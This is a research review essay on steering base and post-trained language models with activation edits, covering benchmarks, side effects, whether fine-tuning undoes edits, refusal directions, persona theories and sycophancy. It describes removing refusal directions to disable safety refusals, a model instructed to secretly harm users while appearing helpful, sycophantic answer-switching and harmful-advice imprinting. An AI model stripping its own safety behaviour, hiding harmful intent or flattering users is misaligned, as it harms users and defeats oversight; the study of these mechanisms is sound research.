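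Sparse autoencoders have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features by matching their activity to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a strength for each feature. Their features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. This was a somewhat easier test than the original benchmark, which fixes the concepts in advance, because they kept only the features that best matched a tag and had a clear effect on the output. A newer steering method, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), beat every other activation method in 12 settings. It did worse than prompting on AxBench but better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

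This ranking can't be assumed to hold for base models. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers trained the tested models to follow instructions, and a base model has had no such training. But steering would also score badly on a base model, because an answer that ignores the instruction gets 0, and Xu's Gemma base models seldom addressed the question, whatever vector Xu added. The gap between trained and extracted vectors is more likely to carry over, since Gröger and colleagues found a large gap in a set of models that included base models.

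The benchmark's concepts are also often too fine-grained, according to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), and mentioning a bridge is very different from being honest or staying in role.

### Damage to other abilities

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench tests for side effects only by measuring fluency and instruction following. A model could therefore score well after losing its ability to do arithmetic.

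O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found damage of this kind. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small post-trained model from Microsoft, and looked at which features were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. One of them raised refusals more than the others. They then held that feature's activity at a fixed value c:

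h ← h + (c − a) d

Here a is the feature's own activity and d is its direction in the residual stream. Where the feature would otherwise be inactive, this amounts to adding the fixed vector c·d. These are the percentages on sets of unsafe and safe prompts, and on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics:

| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
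| Unedited model | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The knowledge test has four options per question, so 36% isn't far above guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's answers, only more wrong ones. On the knowledge test, the model picked option C much more often than the others.

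Scores also fell when the researchers strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead of the one for refusal. The drop was at least as large on some tests, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Strengthening a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also lowered accuracy, with mathematics falling from 78.9% to 60.7%.

Base models have no obvious protection from this damage, because it seems to come from pushing every activation far from its usual range. AlignEZ's gentler edits barely changed base models' factual accuracy, but they had little other effect.

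Bao and colleagues reduced the damage by editing only four tokens: the first two and the last two of the prompt. The model then writes its answer without interference, and the edit reaches the answer only through attention to those tokens. They compared this with adding a trained vector at every token. The percentages of school mathematics problems solved, while steering towards an unrelated concept, were:

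| Model | Unedited | Concept requested in the prompt | Vector at every token | Vector at four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 4.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.9 | 79.2 |

The prompt-only vector lowered performance by 18 to 29 percentage points, more than asking for the concept in words. Some loss is expected, since the model has to bring an irrelevant concept into its solution. The vector also had less influence in long prompts. With about 1,000 tokens of context, the two Gemma models expressed the concept less well with it than with a vector at every token, although the 32B model did better. When the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, vectors at every token were the hardest to override and prompting was the easiest.

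Editing activations only while the model reads the prompt may not work on a base model. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, base models edited this way lost almost all of the pirate trait.

### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a released model for their own purposes, so an edit also has to survive further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this in five post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote two edits into the weights, one that weakened refusal and one that made answers shorter. If W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream and r̂ is the direction of the behaviour, the edits are:

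weaken: W ← W − a r̂ (r̂ᵀW)

strengthen: W ← W + a r̂ (r̂ᵀW)

The term r̂ᵀW is the part of W that writes along r̂, and the coefficient a sets how much of that part to remove or add. With a = 1, the first edit removes the direction completely, as Arditi and colleagues did.

The researchers then trained each edited model in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, in which they estimate that about 0.1% of the responses are refusals. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. They measured how much of an edit's effect remained:

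share kept = (unedited − after training) / (unedited − edited)

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 96% of harmful requests before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after supervised fine-tuning. It kept (96 − 51) / (96 − 1) = 47% of the effect. The refusal rates for all five models were:

| Model | Unedited | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
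| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the effect on average, while reinforcement learning removed only 2%. The two used different data and settings, so the training methods may not explain the gap. The brevity edit lost only 27% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning, though the effect disappeared in SOLAR.

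The obvious explanation would be that training had reversed the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the matrices wrote along r̂ at each stage:

recovery = (‖r̂ᵀW_trained‖ − ‖r̂ᵀW_edited‖) / (‖r̂ᵀW_original‖ − ‖r̂ᵀW_edited‖)

A value of 0 means the edit is intact, and 1 means the matrices write along r̂ as strongly as they did before the edit. The average was 0.004 over all 20 runs, and only about 0.01 even in the runs where refusal came back. Since a matrix could regain its strength along r̂ with a different pattern of weights, the whole change made by training was also compared with the whole edit. Training had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit.

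The models had apparently learned another way to refuse. Glass and colleagues didn't identify it or reapply the edit to see whether it still had any effect. Finding the edit still in the weights doesn't mean that it still works, so anyone relying on an edit needs to test the behaviour after further training. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time where possible, because the vector can then be recomputed.

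These edits changed behaviours the models already had, and a model that can already refuse may need little further training to do so. For an edited base model, by contrast, fine-tuning on conversations would probably reinforce the edit, while fine-tuning on plain documents would push the model back towards continuing text. Glass and colleagues also tested only edits that scale what a matrix already writes, so their results may not hold for a fixed vector built into the biases.

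### Strength, and many behaviours at once

In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the instruction rating for every steering method. In the earlier layers, the concept rating also fell once the strength passed some point.

Combining vectors runs into the same limit. *Creative Collision* (2026) gives a small example with two vectors of length 1 that represent the styles of two film directors. The vectors have a cosine of 0.29, so their average has a length of √((1 + 0.29) / 2) = 0.80. At high strengths, the average produced more coherent text than either vector alone. The paper attributes this to the average's shorter length, which means it changes the activations less at the same strength.

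The same geometry limits how many behaviours can be added together. The sum of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is √n times as long as one of them. To keep the total at the length of a single vector, each has to shrink to 1/√n of its original length, which is 50% for four behaviours and 38% for seven. If every pair had a cosine of 0.29, like the two directors, the shift along each of the seven directions could reach 63%, but part of that would come from what the behaviours share. All three percentages are below the 80% of trained length that the vectors in Gröger and colleagues' tests needed to keep most of their effect.

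Subbiah and colleagues combined up to four style vectors by averaging them after scaling each by its own strength, averaging them at equal length, making them perpendicular before adding them, or adding them at different layers. With all four methods, the styles became much weaker as they added more vectors, and they had to retune the balance between style and coherence for each setting. Spreading the vectors over several layers doesn't avoid the problem, because they still add up in the residual stream.

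In the tool-calling study, the steering directions at the last layer pointed towards the intended word 1.5 to 1.9 times more strongly in post-trained Gemma models than in base ones. If other behaviours are similar, a base model would need a longer vector for the same effect, and so would become incoherent sooner.

Training one set of vectors on every kind of request may produce a shorter combined edit than adding separate vectors does. The Qwen3 instruct vectors were short compared with the activations, but in long conversations the model with them eventually began writing the user's turns. AxBench could not have detected that failure, because it scores single replies of at most 128 tokens.

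## What would success show about how alignment is stored in the weights?

If a small edit made a base model answer questions, end its turns, refuse harmful requests and stay in role, that alone would not show that pretraining had already stored the assistant in the weights and that post-training only selects it. The edit and post-training could produce the same replies in different ways.

### Formats or characters

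In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known form of the selection idea. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with responses, which they chose from community websites or wrote themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of an older OpenAI model trained on human feedback 65% of the time.

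The hypothesis had weaker support on safety. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it gave unsafe responses more often when the intent was implicit.

A small training set also doesn't necessarily mean a small change to the model. Zhou and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights, and the version they chose had trained on about 750,000 tokens of examples, repeated between five and ten times. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters of the hypothesis rely on three seemingly unrelated kinds of evidence: adapting a model with few examples, with few changed parameters, or with a prompt alone. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by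 the length of the shortest program that produces a result.

By that kind of measure, 1,000 examples may be a lot. If each token carried one bit that the base model couldn't predict, the set would contain 750,000 bits, whereas choosing one refusal vector from 160 candidates takes less than 8. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes a related criticism, that earlier studies aligned models by superficial methods only "to a certain degree" and didn't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

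In the persona selection model, post-training selects a character instead of a format. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, argue that predicting human text teaches a model to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example, a prompt x with a response y, as evidence about who is speaking:

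P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

Suppose a base model gives a 10% probability that the writer is a helpful expert, 30% that it is a sarcastic one and 60% that it is a forum user who changes the subject. Their chances of writing a particular helpful reply are 50%, 5% and 1%. After one such reply, the helpful expert's probability rises to 70%, and after two it reaches 97%. If post-training worked like this, a small edit to the activations might have much of the same effect.

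Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can add something. For instance, no character in the pretraining text knows the format in which Anthropic's models call tools, so a model has to learn it later. They also think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates these probabilities.

### Same replies, different causes

The step from a working edit to a theory of post-training combines three claims:

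- The base model represents the behaviour, so that something in its activations or probabilities separates texts that show it from texts that don't.
- One edit is enough to produce the behaviour in the base model.
- Post-training produces the behaviour by making the same change as the edit.

A toy model shows how the first two claims can be true while the last one is false. Suppose the model refuses whenever the two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 5. In the base model, the first coordinate measures how harmful a request is and the second is always 0. Post-training doesn't change the first coordinate, but it trains an earlier layer to write 6 in the second one whenever a request is harmful.

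| Model | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (4, 0), answers | (1, 0), answers |
| Base with (2, 0) added | (6, 0), refuses | (3, 0), answers |
| Post-trained | (4, 6), refuses | (1, 0), answers |
| Edited base, first coordinate then erased | (0, 0), answers | (0, 0), answers |
| Post-trained, first coordinate erased | (0, 6), refuses | (0, 0), answers |

The edited base model and the post-trained model give identical replies. Post-training leaves the first coordinate unchanged, but someone who saw only the replies could easily conclude that post-training strengthens it. Erasing that coordinate reveals the difference, because only the edited model stops refusing.

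So each claim needs its own test. Researchers can check whether a base model represents a behaviour by trying to read it from the model's activations or probabilities. They can check whether an edit is enough by applying it and comparing the result with a post-trained model. To check whether post-training makes the same change, they have to look inside the post-trained model or interfere with it. The experiments with instruct vectors for Qwen3-4B test only whether an edit is enough, because nobody has checked whether Qwen's post-training shifts the activations in a similar direction.

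### What a base model can read

Evidence that base models represent an assistant's traits is fairly strong. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a prediction of the persona selection model: if an assistant's character comes from pretraining, a base model should recognise it. Amram told the post-trained version of OLMo 3 7B that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest. It answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after getting too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked harmful or unusual, then had the base model score the rest:

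Λ = log P(answer | description of a secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | neutral description)

A positive Λ means that the base model assigns the answer a higher probability if it comes from the harmful assistant. One answer is usually weak evidence, so Amram added up Λ over 30 answers. The totals separated the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen set of answers from the harmful assistant had a 94% chance of scoring higher than one from the ordinary assistant. Guessing would give 0.5. When Amram asked models directly which instructions had produced an answer, the AUC was 0.36 for the post-trained model and 0.48 for GPT-4.1.

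The base model therefore has information about characters that a direct question to the post-trained model doesn't bring out. But Amram gave the base model finished answers and a written description of each character. Recognising an assistant's answer is easier than writing one, as Lin and colleagues' token comparisons also showed. The experiment also involved no editing.

### What post-training keeps and what it changes

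Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained models on knowledge, truthfulness and refusal, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

The researchers located knowledge by activation patching. The model read a true statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in the United States", and a false one that differed only in the city, and labelled each one true or false. They copied the activation at one layer and one token from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the knowledge matters. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the Llama base model and its post-trained version correlated at 0.98 or more.

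That figure overstates the similarity a little, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the two maps agree automatically wherever neither shows much effect. In two of the seven sets, the largest difference at a single spot was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, the overall layout survives post-training. When the researchers patched activations between the models, those from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

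For truthfulness, Du and colleagues added or subtracted the difference-of-means vector between true and false statements to flip the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. In the post-trained Llama model, its own vector achieved 62% to 88% of the possible change across six sets of statements, and the base model's vector achieved 66% to 90%. The two differed by at most 4 points on each set. A truthfulness vector from a base model therefore works about as well after post-training as before. This is a narrow sense of truthfulness, since the model only judged simple statements and didn't have to give honest answers of its own.

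Refusal behaved differently. The researchers extracted a refusal direction from each model, then removed it while the model read harmful requests or added it while the model read harmless ones. These are the percentages of requests that each model refused:

| Model | Direction used | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 98 | 0 |
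| | Its own | 1 | 100 |
| | From Tülu 3 8B SFT | 36 | 98 |
| | From the base model | 95 | 8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | None | 99 | 1 |
| | Its own | 79 | 100 |
| | From the base model | 99 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | None | 98 | 2 |
| | Its own | 0 | 75 |
| | From the base model | 87 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | None | 85 | 3 |
| | Its own | 4 | 68 |
| | From the base model | 13 | 27 |

Tülu 3 8B SFT, the supervised fine-tuned version of the Llama base model, behaves much like the toy example. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so that direction is enough to cause refusal. Removing the same direction changed nothing, so the model doesn't depend on it to refuse. Removing the fine-tuned model's own direction still left refusals at 79%.

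Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly. That is a fair summary for Llama and Gemma, but it seems too strong for Qwen, where removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%.

Transfer from the post-trained models to the base models works better. The post-trained models' directions made the Gemma and Qwen base models refuse, and removing those directions from the post-trained models stops almost all their refusals. Combined with the table, this is some of the best evidence that post-training works through something like a single edit. The base models' later layers must already be able to turn those directions into refusals. But in Gemma, the direction extracted from the base model was no substitute, so researchers may be able to find the edit that matches post-training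 only after post-training.

### Less toxic by two routes

A study of toxic language offers a direct comparison between an edit and preference tuning. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-2 medium, a small base model from OpenAI. They fitted a linear classifier to its activations on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The classifier's weights gave them a direction for toxicity, which they subtracted at the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Separately, they tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The results were:

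| | Toxicity score | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Toxicity direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| One neuron's vector subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting the direction closed 85% of the gap between the base model and the tuned one. The researchers chose the subtraction strength so that perplexity rose about as much as it did with tuning. Both methods can also produce the same words. After "You are such a piece of", the base model continued with an insult, while both the tuned model and the model with one neuron's vector subtracted wrote "work".

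To see what DPO had done, the researchers looked at individual neurons. A neuron in an MLP writes a fixed vector v to the residual stream, scaled by an activation m that depends on the current residual stream x:

m = σ(x · k)

Here k is a vector of weights that determines which inputs activate the neuron, and σ is a function that keeps m near zero when x · k is negative. Some of these neurons write vectors that promote swear words and insults. DPO barely changed v and k for these neurons, and every set of weights in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Small changes spread over many layers had shifted x so that these neurons became less active. For example, if the shift moved x · k from 3 to −1, the neuron would write almost nothing.

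So the edit cancelled toxic content at the end of the network, while DPO kept the network from producing much of it. Lee and colleagues call the shift that DPO learned an offset, which resembles a steering vector in form. But the researchers subtracted a toxicity direction that was different from this offset. Yang and colleagues found that DPO works mostly through shifts across all the neurons, which is even harder to explain with a single vector.

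A tuned model also keeps the toxic neurons, and Lee and colleagues made the model toxic again by reactivating them. Training had left the base model's ability to produce toxic text intact and only made it harder to trigger.

### Sycophancy: partly amplified, partly new

Sycophancy is a fault rather than a goal of post-training, but it shows more directly how a behaviour changes between a base model and its descendant. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the prompt states a wrong answer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the run without the stated answer, and measured how far this restored the correct choice:

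effect = (D_patched − D_misled) / (D_plain − D_misled)

D is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the suggested one. If D is 4 without the suggestion and −2 with it, a patch that moves it to −1.3 has an effect of 0.7 / 6, or about 0.12.

The researchers found that in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B model, attention heads in the early layers carry the stated opinion to the last token, and heads in later layers retrieve the answer. Replacing the outputs of four early heads cut the share of misled answers from 100% to 13.5%.

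They then repeated the analysis on the base model, with plainer prompts because it has no chat format. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. The late heads' average effect was almost identical, at 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the post-trained one, while the early heads' average effect was 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the post-trained one. In this case, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already created.

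The doubling may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers picked the ten early heads for their strength in the post-trained model, and heads chosen that way tend to look weaker in other models. A line fitted to all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a milder increase.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, reached a more divided result with 13 models in five families, from base models to finished assistants. They separated how firmly a model holds an answer from how strongly a suggestion moves it:

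push = (lead of the model's answer without the suggestion) − (lead with it)

The lead is the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one. A suggestion with a push of 2 reduces the lead by 2, which changes the model's answer if the lead was 1 but not if it was 3. Post-training made leads two to twenty times as large, so a post-trained model can switch answers less often even when suggestions push it just as much.

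When the suggestion came in the prompt, the base models already gave more weight to some sources than others, such as a professor over a stranger described as usually wrong. Across ten pairs of suggestions in each model family and dataset, the base and post-trained models agreed on the stronger suggestion in 196 of 200 cases. But when the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), the base models mostly kept their answers, while the post-trained models often dropped them. The Tülu models already often dropped their answers after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning.

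In the post-trained Llama model, Chen and colleagues found that a bare objection like this one acts through largely different heads than a stated opinion does. Only four of the ten strongest were the same. They didn't look for those heads in the base model, so it isn't clear whether post-training built them or repurposed existing ones. Either way, an edit that only strengthened the base model's deference to claims in the prompt would miss part of what post-training does. That would be welcome for sycophancy, but the edited model could also lack desirable conversational habits for the same reason.

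### What a failed edit shows

If a small edit fails to produce a behaviour, the base model may still have it, because the failure often comes from the choice of direction. In Gröger and colleagues' work, for example, trained vectors worked and extracted ones didn't.

This explanation could also apply to the refusal results. Du and colleagues took the base model's direction from a different token than the Instruct model's in Llama, and used a plain-text prompt format for the base model and the official chat template for the Instruct model. Some of the difference between the directions may therefore come from the words around the request. In Qwen, where the layer and token were the same, the base model's direction worked much better, although Qwen and Llama also differ in many other ways. Arditi and colleagues found that base models also separate the two kinds of request along the post-trained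 model's direction. A base model may therefore contain the relevant distinction in several places, and the usual extraction method may pick one that post-training doesn't use.

One failed vector isn't enough to show that a behaviour is absent. A trained vector and an edit that varies with the input should also fail. The evidence would be stronger if a simple classifier, like the one Gröger and colleagues used, couldn't extract the needed information from the base model's activations.

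The search for representations is biased in the opposite direction. Marks and colleagues note that representations reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates. If so, researchers would mostly find the reused ones and overestimate how much of the assistant came from pretraining.

### Outside the conversation

Many tests of assistant behaviour cover only the assistant's replies, so they can miss differences on other text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Post-training had made the assistant's behaviour depend on the chat format. A vector added at every token applies with or without that format, so it might turn all text into an assistant's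 reply. Comparing an edited model and a post-trained one on ordinary documents would show whether the two methods had changed the model in the same way.

Post-training can also affect text outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which the user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to choose when it can, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and when asked to continue it, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the corresponding base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probabilities. It is not obvious why post-training would have this effect if it only selected a character for the assistant's turns.

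*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different difficulty for the idea of a separate Assistant character. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training only on harmless stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In other experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful ones, than from dismissive ones.

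The stories contained no AI characters, and according to the paper, the result may conflict with the persona selection model. The result fits better with the idea that similar characters share dispositions in the weights. An edit that moves a base model towards "helpful expert" may therefore also produce the other behaviours that helpful experts show in the training text.

### Long reinforcement learning

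Most of this evidence comes from small models and short exchanges. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and can't hold a useful conversation. Du and colleagues studied models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion. Yao and colleagues included some larger models, but they read only one answer letter from each reply and stopped after two turns. They also say their design doesn't cover models that reason before answering.

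Current assistants may also go through long reinforcement learning on coding, research and computer tasks that take many steps. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will make a model less similar to its base and allow more behaviour that no character from pretraining explains. They cite conflicting evidence on how much post-training can teach. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Their intuition is that the persona selection model did not become noticeably less useful during 2025, although post-training grew a lot that year.

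One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* expects long training on tasks to gradually distort the assistant's character, for example by changing what "honest" means to it, rather than replace it with another character. That would be hard to detect with a persona vector from the base model, because the honesty direction could remain while the behaviour it produces changes.

The results on mathematical reasoning suggest the opposite, since Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids came closest to models trained by reinforcement learning. But their problems had short, checkable answers, and the thinking model determined when to steer. No one has shown that an edit can supply the judgement needed for hours of work with tools, such as knowing when to stop and ask for permission.

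### If conversion is easy, is alignment fragile?

If an assistant is made by adding a vector to a base model's activations, anyone who can edit the activations can subtract the vector and recover the original base model exactly. Anyone could do this if the weights were published. When the model runs on a company's own servers and users see only its text, the vector is no easier for them to reach than the weights, and the main risk would be prompts that push the activations back toward the base model's.

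Post-trained models can be fragile even if post-training didn't work through an edit that researchers could find in the base model. Removing the base model's refusal direction barely affected Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%. This refusal is fragile because the finished model depends on one direction, and it matters little whether pretraining or post-training created that direction.

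Spreading a behaviour over many directions might make it harder to remove. The Tülu model still refused 79% of the time after its own refusal direction was removed, which suggests this. Spreading the behaviour would also make it harder to install with a small edit. A method that easily turned a base model into an assistant would probably rely on a few strong directions, and anyone who wanted to remove them would know where to find them. Glass and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can bring refusal back without undoing the edit that removed it, so fine-tuning might also give a model a way round its safety training.

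If a base model contains a helpful assistant that a small push can select, it also contains harmful characters that a small push can select. Marks and colleagues interpret some known failures this way. For example, a model trained to write insecure code also expressed wishes to harm people, which would make sense if the training had raised the probability of a malicious character.

A commenter on the post objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Marks and colleagues' approach would be more convincing if it predicted such results in advance, as Amram's experiment tried to do. Researchers could do the same for editing by choosing a direction from the base model, predicting which parts of the post-trained model's behaviour will disappear when they remove it,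 and only then running the test.
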